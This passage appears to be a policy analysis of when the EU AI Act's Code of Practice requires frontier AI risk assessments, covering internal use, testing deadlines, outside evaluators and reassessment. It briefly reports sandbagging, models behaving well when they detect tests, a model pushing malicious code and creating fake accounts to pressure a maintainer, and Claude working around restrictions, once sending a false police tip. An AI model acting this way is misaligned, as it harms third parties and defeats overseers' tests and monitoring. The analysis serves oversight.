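A well-chosen trigger point is of little use if the test result is misleading. Halfway through its first training run, a model can continue a text but often follows instructions poorly. It might fail a hacking exercise because it doesn't stay on task, then pass once it has had a few weeks of reinforcement learning and has a tool for running code. OpenAI treats any one-time test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model may be able to do in real use. It is also studying "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in tests than under real conditions. Managers could therefore do harm if they took a low score during training as proof of safety.

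Companies have tried to allow for later improvements to a model. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic counted a model as having a dangerous ability if extra techniques, such as fine-tuning, tools and better prompts, could add that ability for less than 1% of the total training cost. For a model that cost $500 million to train, the limit would be $5 million. By 2025, Anthropic's comprehensive tests required at least basic fine-tuning, so that the test version followed instructions, used tools and rarely refused. These steps make results more reliable, but they take time and money, and a light evaluation that included all of them would no longer be quick.

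The case for light evaluations is that they only need to give a warning. Later training usually adds abilities, so if an unfinished model does well on a dangerous task, the finished one probably will too. The developer can then start on safeguards early. OpenAI noted in 2023 that many safeguards need considerable lead time. Under its current framework, it begins work on them once a system appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. A low score means only that this test has given no reason for alarm so far.

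This defence works only if the developer sets the warning level low enough. Suppose a score of 60% would indicate danger, and later training and tools usually add 25 percentage points. A checkpoint that scores 45% will probably finish at about 70%, but a warning level of 60% would miss it. Lowering the level to 35% would catch it but also produce more false alarms. Measure 1.2 does not require such a margin for light evaluations, and past gains may not predict the next one well. Anthropic had the same difficulty when it tried to predict its sixfold buffer.

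Adding tests is therefore a better solution than dropping the early ones. A developer can test again after each round of post-training and whenever it gives the model important new tools, both of which fit the Code's list of trigger points. Waiting until post-training is over to run the first test would give a more accurate result, but the developer's own staff might already be using the model by then.

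## Use inside the company before release

A developer's staff may use a new model for months before its public release. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4, which was available inside OpenAI for six months before release. During such a period, a model may review the company's security or help to train its successor. If the developer leaves its full assessment until just before release, the model may already have done months of this work.

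Several incidents in 2026 involved no customers. One was the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during internal cybersecurity testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, switched off the cyber safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 for a test. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in October that no harm resulted.

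Also in October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal.

### What the Code requires before first use

Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, a signatory may proceed only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. This rule also applies to "use" of a model, which the glossary in Samwald and colleagues defines as use "by the Signatory or other actors", so it includes use by the developer's own staff. But the Code's fixed deadline for the first full assessment is when the model is placed on the market, which may be long after staff start using it.

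On a strict reading, a developer can't find a risk acceptable before it has fully assessed it. Measure 4.1 requires the developer to consider at least what it learned from identifying and analysing the risks when it decides whether they are acceptable. Those two steps and the decision itself are three of the four steps in the full assessment, and the fourth applies only if the risk is unacceptable. A developer would therefore have to do nearly all of the full assessment before its engineers could start using the model.

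A more lenient reading fits the deadline better. If the drafters had wanted a full assessment before internal use, they could have specified that point, as they did with placing on the market. The Code also calls for scrutiny in proportion to the risk at each point in the lifecycle. A developer might therefore rely on a light evaluation and the parts of its previous model's assessment that still apply. Even on this reading, a signatory would break Measure 4.2 if it gave a covered model to its staff without deciding whether the risk was acceptable.

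The developer also can't limit its assessment to the version it plans to sell. In the Code, "model" generally includes the most advanced versions and those with few or no safeguards, which may never leave the company. This matters most when an earlier version is already on sale. The Commission treats further training by the same developer as part of one model's life, so an improved version used internally seems to belong to a model already on the market. A newly trained base model is a harder case, because no version of it has reached the market.

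The AI Office may learn about a model's internal use only after it has happened. The Model Report, due around the time of release, must describe how the developer has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. A developer does not have to write a report for a model it never puts on the market, but its report on a released model must outline how it intends to improve that model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. The AI Office could therefore first learn that a developer has a more powerful internal model from the report on a released one.

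### Can internal use count as placing on the market?

The AI Act does not expressly settle whether a company's internal use of a model can count as placing it on the market. If it can, the full assessment is due before staff start using the model. California's SB 53 is clearer, because it requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models.

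The argument against coverage starts with Article 2 of the Act, which treats AI systems and general-purpose models differently. A system is a model combined with the other parts that make it usable, such as an interface and tools. The Act applies to companies that place systems on the market or put them into service, and putting a system into service includes supplying it for "own use in the Union". For general-purpose models, Article 2 lists only placing on the market. Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

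Pistillo's main reply relies on a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of the EU AI Act. According to *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. If a company connects an unreleased model to a code editor and its internal software, then gives the resulting coding agent to engineers in Paris, it has supplied an AI system for its own use in the EU. By the recital's logic, the model inside that agent is now on the market, although no customer has seen it. Engineers get little from a model without tools, so most serious internal use in the EU would count.

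But the same recital says the duties for models do not apply to "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. An assistant that summarises staff meetings would probably be exempt, while one that screens job applicants would not. A model that writes code for the company's next chatbot is harder to classify. The company could argue that the model is useful but not essential, since engineers could write the code themselves. That argument is weaker if the company counted on the model's help when it set staffing and release dates.

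The next sentence of the recital adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Because this comes straight after the exception, "always" seems to mean that the exception doesn't apply to these models. A developer could answer that the "relevant" obligations are only those that apply once a model is on the market, in which case the sentence would not settle whether internal use before release is covered.

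A recital can help to interpret a rule but can't override one, according to rulings of the EU's Court of Justice that Pistillo cites. Those who argue that internal use is covered therefore need a basis in the articles. Their best one is the definition of making a model available on the market, which covers supply for "use on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free. Pistillo points out that another EU regulation counts use in a company's own business as commercial activity, and that the Commission's guidelines list use for internal processes among their examples of placing a model on the market. Pistillo concedes, however, that this reading stretches the ordinary meaning of the phrase and would leave little difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

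Another argument for covering internal models is that if the Act applied to internal systems but not to the general-purpose models inside them, it would cover a company's narrow in-house tools and miss its most capable ones. But lawmakers may have accepted this, since they gave general-purpose models lighter duties than AI systems in other respects.

### The exemptions for research and testing

A developer could also invoke Article 2(6) for a model that helps to invent better AI. The article exempts models and systems developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo thinks the exemption is narrow, because the Act separates scientific research from research aimed at products. A model used both to run experiments and to write product code has more than one purpose.

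Pistillo borrows the distinction between scientific and product research from REACH, the EU's law on chemicals. REACH treats research as scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year. Improving a production process in a factory counts as product research. By analogy, small models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, to study the failure, would count as scientific research, while an agent that improves the company's main training process would count as product research.

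The analogy is helpful but loose, because nobody has defined the AI equivalent of a tonne. Companies could instead cite the EU's data protection law, whose recitals interpret scientific research broadly to include applied and privately funded work.

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the AI Act before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where Pistillo works, takes this to cover early experiments, pre-training and later training. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's view that risk assessment should begin with the main training run. The two are compatible if the duties apply to a model because its developer will release it, and therefore also cover its development before release. But this reasoning would not extend the duties to a model that the developer never intends to release.

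The exclusion also makes it important whether a company is testing a model or using it, and the company has some control over which label applies. It could call six months of everyday coding an extended test. A test can also do damage outside the company, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

Pistillo calls the whole question open. For a covered model that staff in the EU use to build commercial products, the case for coverage looks stronger, mainly because the Commission's own examples support it and the Commission enforces these rules. It is weaker for a model used only in contained experiments. The difference in timing can be large:

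| Situation | If internal use is not placing on the market | If it is |
|---|---|---|
| EU staff use a model for six months before its release | Full assessment due before release | Full assessment due six months earlier |
| EU staff use a model that the company never releases | No full assessment due | Full assessment due before first use |
| Only staff outside the EU use the model before release | Full assessment due before release | Probably the same |

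The last row suggests that a developer could avoid the rule by keeping a new model away from its European offices until release. Article 2 also covers foreign AI systems whose output people use in the EU, such as research results sent to a European team. However, that provision concerns systems, so it would not by itself show that the model was on the market.

### Early access for selected partners

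Giving a model to a few outside companies is easier to classify. The Act's definition sets no minimum number of customers and includes free supply. If a developer gave three banks in Frankfurt an unreleased model for their daily work, it would very probably have placed the model on the market, even if everyone else had to wait four more months. The developer would have to complete the full assessment before the banks got access.

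The Code's drafters apparently considered a model to be on the market even when its release is limited. One of the Code's example safeguards is to give vetted users access first and gradually widen it based on "post-market monitoring", which the glossary defines as monitoring after a model is placed on the market. A staged release can reduce risk, but it doesn't postpone the assessment.

There are two likely exceptions. The first is giving a model to outside experts only to test it for dangers, because they are helping to develop it and the Act excludes testing before a model reaches the market. The second is sharing a model only with early partners outside the EU, because it hasn't reached the EU market. A developer could therefore run a long preview with American companies before the full assessment was due, although Measure 4.2 would still require the developer to determine that the risks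 of that use were acceptable.

### What the companies' own rules require

The clearest published deadline is the 30-day rule in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy. It applies to internal models that the company determines could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public. The rule covers "high-stakes misalignment", in which a model that the company relies on heavily, with access to sensitive assets, might carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe. It also covers risks from automated research, in which models could greatly speed up the work of large research teams.

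The analysis can come long after first use. If engineers started using a model on 1 March and Anthropic concluded on 20 April that it posed significantly greater risks, the analysis would be due on 20 May, after 80 days of use. The rule does not require the company to withdraw the model while it writes the analysis. The rule also does not cover help with biological weapons, for which the policy focuses on misuse by customers and theft of the model.

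Anthropic's discretion has one useful limit, which applies when it uses a model for large-scale, fully autonomous research. It must then treat the model as posing significantly greater risks for the purposes of its regular Risk Reports. If Anthropic decides to use such a model between reports, a later report must explain the decision and whether it still looks reasonable. Outsiders can then judge the decision, but only after the model has been in use.

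OpenAI's Preparedness Framework can require tests of a model that the company never plans to sell. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, the framework covers "significant agents deployed only internally" if they substantially advance the frontier of capability. The required safeguards depend on the area of risk. If a model reaches the High level for cybersecurity, OpenAI must protect it against theft and probably also add safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. According to the commentary, it is unclear whether the misalignment safeguards are required only if the model can also work autonomously for long periods.

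OpenAI's framework requires only security controls for a model at the High level for AI self-improvement. That level describes a model whose use inside the company would be like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. This is a strange gap, because security controls protect against theft, which is only one of the things that could go wrong with internal use. At the Critical level, according to The Decoder, the framework requires safeguards during development.

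According to the commentary, the evidence that OpenAI would accept for misalignment safeguards is also doubtful, because it could include good behaviour in tests. A model that takes a harmful action in one task out of 100,000 has about a 99% chance of completing 1,000 tests without taking one. If staff then gave it a million tasks, it would take about ten harmful actions. A model that deliberately behaved well when it detected signs of a test would be even harder to catch. Developers therefore have reason to monitor internal use as well as to test models before it starts.

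OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that automated detectors now check a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. These look for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The company estimates that monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of that used to run the monitored models.

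OpenAI's later documents move towards assessing a model before it is used. In September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though the company was still writing the framework for this. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* made internal deployment a separate stage between research and release, during which the company tests alignment and closely monitors behaviour. Neither document sets a deadline for showing the results to the public or a regulator.

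Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to internal use in September 2025. If a model reached one of its thresholds for AI research, the company would assess whether it had reduced the risks to a manageable level before deploying the model internally on a large scale. According to Pistillo, a model reaches the higher threshold if it could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. As written, this is stricter than Anthropic's rule because the review comes before use. But it applies only once a model reaches a threshold, and Google DeepMind decides what counts as large-scale.

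Under Meta's framework of February 2025, if a model reaches the "high" risk level, Meta will not release it and will limit access to a core research team. Limiting access reduces the number of people who can misuse the model, but the team can still give it powerful tools.

### Astra before its release

Until early August 2026, OpenAI's new monitoring rules covered reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, for models at least as capable as its Sol model. On 7 August, before releasing Astra, the company determined that the model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It then extended the monitoring requirement to all use of Astra that involved tools. The wider rule suggests that staff were also using the model for other work, or soon would be.

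In a public statement on 18 August, OpenAI disclosed the wider monitoring and a slowdown in its training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, after more tests. By then the company believed that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It released the model on 3 September.

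The release came 27 days after the first determination. Under a 30-day rule like Anthropic's, the deadline would have been 6 September, and OpenAI had published its main conclusions by then. But Anthropic's rule might not have applied, because it covers a finding about cyberattacks only if the finding also points to greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

Assuming OpenAI released Astra in the EU on the same day, the full assessment was due under the Code by 3 September. If internal use counts as placing on the market, it was due before OpenAI's European staff first used the model. OpenAI did not say in its August statement when its staff began using Astra, so outsiders can't work out how much earlier that deadline would have been.

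## The full assessment before release

The Code sets only one firm deadline for testing. A developer must complete the full assessment by the day it places a covered model on the EU market, and it must normally give the AI Office a Model Report by then too. The leading companies were already testing their models before release when the Code came out in July 2025, but the Code specifies much more of the work than their frameworks do. Some of that work takes weeks, so in practice a developer has to start testing well before release.

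### The four steps

The developer first identifies the risks. It must consider four for every covered model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, which means using a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must also search for other risks under five broad headings, such as public health and fundamental rights. Samwald and colleagues give examples of these other risks, from major accidents to privacy and the concentration of power. For each identified risk, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm could happen.

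In the second step, the developer analyses each risk. It gathers outside information, tests the model, works out how the model's abilities could lead to harm, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. Suppose one scenario is a criminal gang using the model to break into hospital networks. The developer might study past attacks to see where they failed, test whether the model can do the parts that gangs find hardest, and estimate how many more attacks would succeed each year. The estimate can be a number or a rating such as "moderate".

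In the third step, the developer decides whether the risks are acceptable, both individually and together. It compares its results with the risk tiers in its Code Framework and adds a safety margin. The margin must allow for tests that understate the model's abilities, abilities that improve after the test, and safeguards that users find ways around. If a developer's past tests have usually understated the risk, for example, it should set a stricter limit.

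If the risks are not acceptable, the fourth step is to add safeguards and return to the first step. The developer does not have to redo parts of the assessment that still hold. For example, if it added a filter for dangerous biology questions, it would have to test the filter but could probably keep its analysis of cyberattacks.

OpenAI's published tiers don't fully fit these rules. The Code requires tiers for the four compulsory risks, which include harmful manipulation, and allows other criteria instead only for risks outside those four. The public summary of OpenAI's Code Framework has no tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and argues that monitoring after release often works better than testing a model beforehand. That is reasonable for influence operations, which depend on how many accounts use a model together. But the Code still requires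 tests, and the methods it suggests include simulations and studies with human participants.

OpenAI's scale for cyberattacks, which ends at Tier 3, has a different problem. Measure 4.1 requires the scale to include at least one tier that the model has not reached. OpenAI described Astra in nearly the same terms as a Tier 3 model, so it probably needed a fourth tier to complete the third step properly. The unredacted Framework may include one.

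### Testing the model at full strength

The tests in a full assessment must meet the standards in Appendix 3 of the Code, which do not apply to light evaluations. The most demanding standard covers elicitation, which means bringing out everything a model can do. Developers must use state-of-the-art techniques and at least match the skill of the people who might misuse the model. For example, if the scenario involves a gang that can retrain a model to stop refusing requests, the testers must do the same. They must also give the model the tools that customers are likely to connect to it.

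Elicitation can reverse a test's result. If a model succeeds at a hacking task in 5% of attempts, a tester who tries once will probably record a failure. Assuming the attempts are independent, an attacker who can try 50 times and can tell when an attempt has worked has about a 92% chance of at least one success. Allowing only one attempt is therefore a poor way to measure what that attacker could do with the model.

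The developer must also give testers suitable access, including, where appropriate, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, the model's written reasoning and technical data from inside the model. The team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, so programmers could not assess biological weapons alone. Where the case for release depends on a safeguard, the team must test whether people can defeat that safeguard.

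All this takes longer than running a set of automated questions. Testers may need to build tools for the model, fix faults in the test environment and read through the results by hand. A software bug can make a model look harmless, and the Code requires developers to provide engineering support to check for such errors.

### Twenty business days

Appendix 3 requires developers to give evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. It gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. For a release on 1 June 2027, testing should therefore start by about 4 May, ignoring public holidays.

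The figure is an example, so a developer could defend a shorter period for a simple test it had run many times, while a new method might need longer. Developers can also test for several risks at once, so testing for four risks need not take 80 days.

Starting on 4 May would leave no time for delays. The tests would end on 31 May, and the developer would have to interpret the results, decide whether the risks were acceptable and finish its report by the next day. To allow another ten business days for retesting improved safeguards, it would have to start by 20 April.

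The date also affects training. The first-time signatory described earlier planned to start a six-week main training run on 8 March and release the model on 1 June. That run would end on 19 April, leaving 15 days for post-training before tests should begin. The developer would probably have to test an unfinished version or postpone the release.

The Code does not forbid testing an unfinished version or set a date after which the model must stay unchanged. But the more the developer trains the model after the tests, the less the results apply to the model it releases. The developer would have to allow for this in its safety margin or repeat the tests whose results are most likely to change. A company that keeps improving a model until the day before release can't easily do either.

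### Outside evaluators

For each systemic risk, a signatory must have both its own staff and independent external evaluators test the model. The standard for adequate time, including the 20-day example, also applies to the external evaluators. The signatory can't store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without permission. It must include any available reports from them in the Model Report, subject to confidentiality, but the evaluators decide whether to publish their findings.

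The Code makes two exceptions, one for models similar to a model already considered safe and one for developers that looked early for qualified evaluators but couldn't appoint any. Samwald and colleagues give a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. For a release on 1 June, a developer would have to open such a call by 6 April to leave 20 business days for testing. If nobody suitable came forward, the developer could release the model without outside tests but would have to account for the extra uncertainty when judging the risk.

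Industry representatives objected to terms like these while the Code was still in draft. They argued that developers normally gave a few chosen assessors access under strict conditions, before or after release. On this point, the final text goes beyond what companies considered normal.

OpenAI's published rule is weaker than the Code's. In its summary, OpenAI says it "may" seek input from outside experts, including independent evaluators. A developer that promised only this could skip outside testing whenever it was short of time. OpenAI (2026) published the summary on 28 May and presented it as an explanation of how its practices align with the Code, so the summary's age is unlikely to explain the difference. The unredacted Framework may contain a firmer promise.

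It is also unclear who counts as independent. Under the Code's glossary, an evaluator must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or in its management. A small research group that gets most of its income from one AI company might not qualify, even if nobody at the company tried to influence its findings. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a scoring system that the AI Office proposed at a workshop on 15 July 2026. Experts from 19 organisations attended, and their suggestions included changes to the criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office published its response on 21 October but stressed that its views could change. Until it settles them, a developer risks choosing an evaluator that the AI Office later considers unsuitable.

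In November 2026, OpenAI began a pilot in which outside assessors work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as participants. They examine model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems in a secure on-site environment, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Assessors already inside the company could start testing a new model sooner than a group that first had to negotiate access. But working this closely with OpenAI might make them less independent, which is presumably why the rules include cooling-off periods.

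### Models similar to one already assessed

The Code reduces some duties for a "similarly safe or safer" model, because a developer that releases a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model would gain little from repeating every test. The developer compares the new model with a reference model separately for each risk.

A reference model must either have been on the market before the Code appeared on 10 July 2025, or have passed the full assessment and had its Model Report received by the AI Office. The developer must also know enough about the reference model and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The developer can use another company's model if it has access to all the information it would need to assess that model itself, including its parameters.

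The new model must then meet three conditions. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. Its scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from measurement error and small gains that do not materially increase the risk. No other known difference, for example in its tools or safeguards, can make it materially riskier.

Suppose the reference model scores 71% on a biology benchmark and 58% on a hacking benchmark, and a cheaper new model scores 70% and 49%. The new model would probably qualify for both risks. If it scored 66% on hacking instead, it would probably need outside tests for cyberattacks but could still qualify for biological risk.

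If a model qualifies for a risk, the developer does not need external evaluators for that risk. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer also need not make the regular six-monthly update to the Model Report or publish a summary of it. The developer must still identify the model's risks, run the benchmarks and give the AI Office a Model Report that justifies the comparison. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

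The exemption therefore does little for a company's most capable new model, which will usually beat its predecessor by more than a negligible margin. It is more useful for small versions and modest updates. The exemption is generous about models from before July 2025, since a developer can rely on one that never went through the Code's assessment.

Repeated use of the exemption could also hide gradual change. A developer might compare model B with model A, then C with B, and so on. If each model scored half a point higher than the last, the tenth model after A would score five points above it, although no single increase looked important. The Code doesn't clearly rule this out, because a similarly safe model can become a reference model once its assessment is complete. The required safety margin and the test for other reasons for concern should limit this gradual change, but comparing every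 model with the last one that outsiders had tested would be a better safeguard.

### When the Model Report is due

The Model Report sets out the developer's case for releasing the model. It must explain why the risks are acceptable, how the company made the decision, and under what foreseeable conditions the justification would fail. It must also include relevant test results, the methods used to obtain them, at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards.

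The developer must give the AI Office this report by the time it releases the model, unredacted except where national security laws require redactions. The AI Office may therefore receive the report on the day of release. It will usually have had the Code Framework for longer, but it is not guaranteed any time to study the model's results before customers can use the model.

The developer can also deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, but it must then provide an interim report without delay. Under Measure 7.7, as published by the Future of Life Institute, the interim report must cover the developer's reasons for going ahead and anything about the model that materially changes the wider risk landscape, such as a new and much more efficient way to train models. The detailed test results and the reports from outside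 evaluators can wait for the full report.

For a release on 1 June 2027, the main dates are:

| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 6 April | Last day to open a 20-day public call for outside evaluators, if the developer needs one |
| 4 May | Last day to start tests that take 20 business days |
| 31 May | The tests end |
| 1 June | Release; the AI Office receives the Model Report or, if the developer uses the delay, an interim one |
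| 22 June | Last day for a delayed Model Report |

*Public holidays would move the dates that depend on business days.*

The delay applies only to the paperwork. A developer must still complete the full assessment before release, so it can't release the model on 1 June and finish its tests by 22 June. But the AI Office would find it hard to check during those three weeks whether the assessment was complete, since it would have the company's conclusions without most of the evidence. The Code doesn't explain how the AI Office decides whether a developer is acting in good faith, or whether a developer must ask before using the delay.

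### What the companies' own rules require

OpenAI's procedure before release is the most similar to the Code's. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI first reports on what the model can do, and an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the model has reached the High or Critical level. If it has, the company prepares a second report, on safeguards, which the group also reviews before OpenAI's leadership decides. These two reviews cover roughly the second, third and fourth steps of the Code's assessment. The main difference is in the first step, where the framework uses a fixed list of three areas and the Code requires a new search for risks with each model.

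According to the summary of its Code Framework, OpenAI's automated tests can rule out a new risk tier but can't prove that a model has reached one, so OpenAI makes a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence. The company has sometimes treated a model as dangerous because it couldn't rule the danger out. The summary sets no minimum testing period.

If a new frontier model reaches one of Google DeepMind's critical levels in its full capability assessment, it must also undergo a review before external deployment. The review considers whether safeguards have reduced the risk to a manageable level. Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind decides how long the work should take.

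Anthropic's policy leaves more to the company's judgement. It requires a new analysis only for a significantly more capable model, so Anthropic could release a somewhat better one without any. A series of small improvements can still require a new analysis, because Anthropic must compare each new model with those already covered by a public analysis. In practice, Anthropic usually publishes a system card, a long account of a model's tests and safeguards, when it releases a major model. The system card resembles the Code's Model Report in content, but it is written for the public.

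Other companies' public rules are less extensive. Meta would withhold a model at its "high" risk level but has not accepted the Code's testing standards. Mistral AI apparently had no public framework at the end of 2025, but it would still have to complete the full assessment for any covered model because it signed the Code.

None of the three leading companies' frameworks sets a minimum testing time comparable to the Code's 20-day example. This matters most just before a launch, when managers have a strong commercial reason to shorten the tests.

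### Late and missing reports in 2025

All the companies in the following cases had promised in Seoul to assess their models before deployment and to be open about how they did so. In 2025, several of them released important models before publishing a safety report or without publishing one.

| Model | First release | Public safety report | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
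| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Mid-April 2025 | About three weeks |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | – |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |

Google said it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experiment and would publish a report when the model became generally available. OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so did not need its own system card. Both explanations relied on categories the companies had defined themselves.

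Google and OpenAI may well have finished their tests on time and published the reports late. But until a report appears, outsiders can't tell whether the company ran the tests, and by then millions of people may be using the model.

Most of these releases predate the Code, and all predate 2 August 2025, when the Act's duties for new general-purpose models took effect. Google's explanation would not be valid under the Code if the model was covered, because an experimental version offered to the public in the EU is on the market. A delay of about three weeks would be close to the limit of 15 business days and would require an interim report. Grok 4's 42-day delay would far exceed the limit. The European Commission lists xAI as a signatory, so xAI must now keep to that limit for its covered models.

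If GPT-4.1 was a covered model, OpenAI would have had to give the AI Office a Model Report, whether or not OpenAI considered the model to be at the frontier. But if the model also counted as similarly safe to an earlier one, OpenAI would not have had to publish even a summary.

The Code's deadlines cover only what companies send to the AI Office. Measure 10.2 requires companies to publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it sets no date for doing so. A company could therefore meet every deadline in the Code and still keep the public waiting as long as it waited for Grok 4's report. A company that releases its system card at launch already does more than the Code clearly requires on publication.

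Companies also gave outside testers varying amounts of time. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to examine OpenAI's o3 model before its planned release, whereas testing of GPT-4 had lasted about six months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. METR had access to early versions of o3 for about three weeks, and to GPT-5 for about four weeks before its release in August 2025.

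Four weeks equals the 20 business days that the Code gives as an example, so a leading company could meet that figure in 2025. Less than a week falls short of it. The six months for GPT-4 suggest that the Code's figure was modest by older standards, although testers in 2023 had fewer ready-made tests and had to develop more of their own methods.

### Astra's release in 2026

OpenAI was much more open before it released Astra. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed the possible Critical rating on 7 August, almost four weeks before the release. The disclosure was based on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days.

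The sequence resembles the Code's process. After a first set of results raised concern, the company tested further, found that the model needed more protection and added it before release. OpenAI had 20 business days from the first announcement to the release on 3 September, counting both dates. However, it also had to improve the safeguards in that time, and some tests had started earlier, so the figure does not show how long any team had for its tests.

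The quality of an assessment also depends on who does it. Constantin reports that OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for the Preparedness Framework in July 2026, weeks before it had to apply the framework's highest level for the first time. OpenAI described the move as streamlining ahead of a possible stock market listing. Other staff evidently carried out the tests, and the early warning suggests that the procedure still worked. But the Code requires qualified, adequately staffed teams, and a developer that reorganises its safety work just before a major assessment should be able to show the AI Office that it still has them.

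## Reassessment after release

A model can become riskier after its release even if nobody trains it further. Under the Code, a developer must therefore reopen its full assessment when something undermines its case for accepting the risks. It must usually also do so every six months for its most capable models.

### What reopens an assessment

Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds in some material way. The signatory must base the update on a new full assessment.

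The developer has already named some of these grounds, because the first Model Report must list foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. For example, a developer might have written that its justification depends on a filter that stops 95% of dangerous biology requests. If users found a way to get half of those requests past the filter, the developer would have to reopen the assessment.

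Samwald and colleagues list several other examples. One is a material change in the model's abilities, tendencies or affordances, whether from further post-training, new tools or more inference compute (the computing power a model uses to work on a task). Another is a change in how people use the model. A chatbot that starts to run a hospital's computer network poses different risks, even if the model is the same.

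Serious incidents and near misses are also reasons to reassess, including those that involve a similar model from another company. Better tests are another reason. For example, if researchers publish a method that lets a model complete twice as many hacking tasks as before, the developer's old results understate the risk.

The deadline for reassessment depends on what prompted it. If the developer deliberately changes the model in a way that calls for an update, it must finish the assessment and the updated report before it offers the changed version in the EU. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time" after it learns of the problem. The Code could have set a limit for these cases, such as 30 days after discovery, even though nobody can know in advance when a new attack will be found.

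### Monitoring a released model

Measure 3.5 requires developers to carry out post-market monitoring for new risks for as long as the model is available. The suggested methods include collecting user feedback, paying outsiders who find flaws, watching known malware and public forums for signs of misuse, and analysing usage records in ways that protect privacy. A developer that builds its own products on the model must also monitor the model in those products.

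The developer must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, including its written reasoning, and to the variant with the fewest safeguards. This requirement doesn't apply if the model counts as similarly safe to an earlier one for the risk in question. The developer must publish its criteria for choosing these evaluators. It can't retaliate against them for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules. Its disclosure procedure can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days.

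This gives outsiders a way to prompt a reassessment that the developer would rather avoid. If an outside evaluator found that the model could plan a cyberattack, and the developer's own tests had missed that ability, the developer would have to consider whether its Model Report was still accurate.

Monitoring matters most for risks that are hard to test in advance, such as harmful manipulation. It works less well for models whose parameters anyone can download, since the developer can't see what people do with them on their own computers.

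### Six-monthly updates and yearly reviews

Even if nothing has gone wrong, a signatory must give the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months for any model that is among its most capable on the market. It can skip the update in three cases:

- The model's capabilities, propensities (behavioural tendencies) and affordances have not changed since the last report.
- The developer will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
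- The model counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk identified.

Under the second exception, a developer does not have to reassess a model if it is about to release a more capable one. But the older model may stay on sale for years. Once it is no longer among the company's most capable models, the company no longer has to reassess it every six months, and must do so only if there is a specific reason for concern. A company that often releases stronger models may therefore rarely have to make a regular update.

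The developer must review its Code Framework on a separate cycle, at least every 12 months, counting from when it places a model on the market. It must do so sooner if it has reason to think that it isn't following the Framework or that the Framework is inadequate. As well as looking back, the developer must consider how it expects to build, release and use its models over the next 12 months. If it finds a risk that it will break its own rules, it must write a plan to prevent that.

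A serious incident can bring this review forward. In August 2026, OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in response to the kind of events that are grounds for an early review under the Code.

### Incident deadlines

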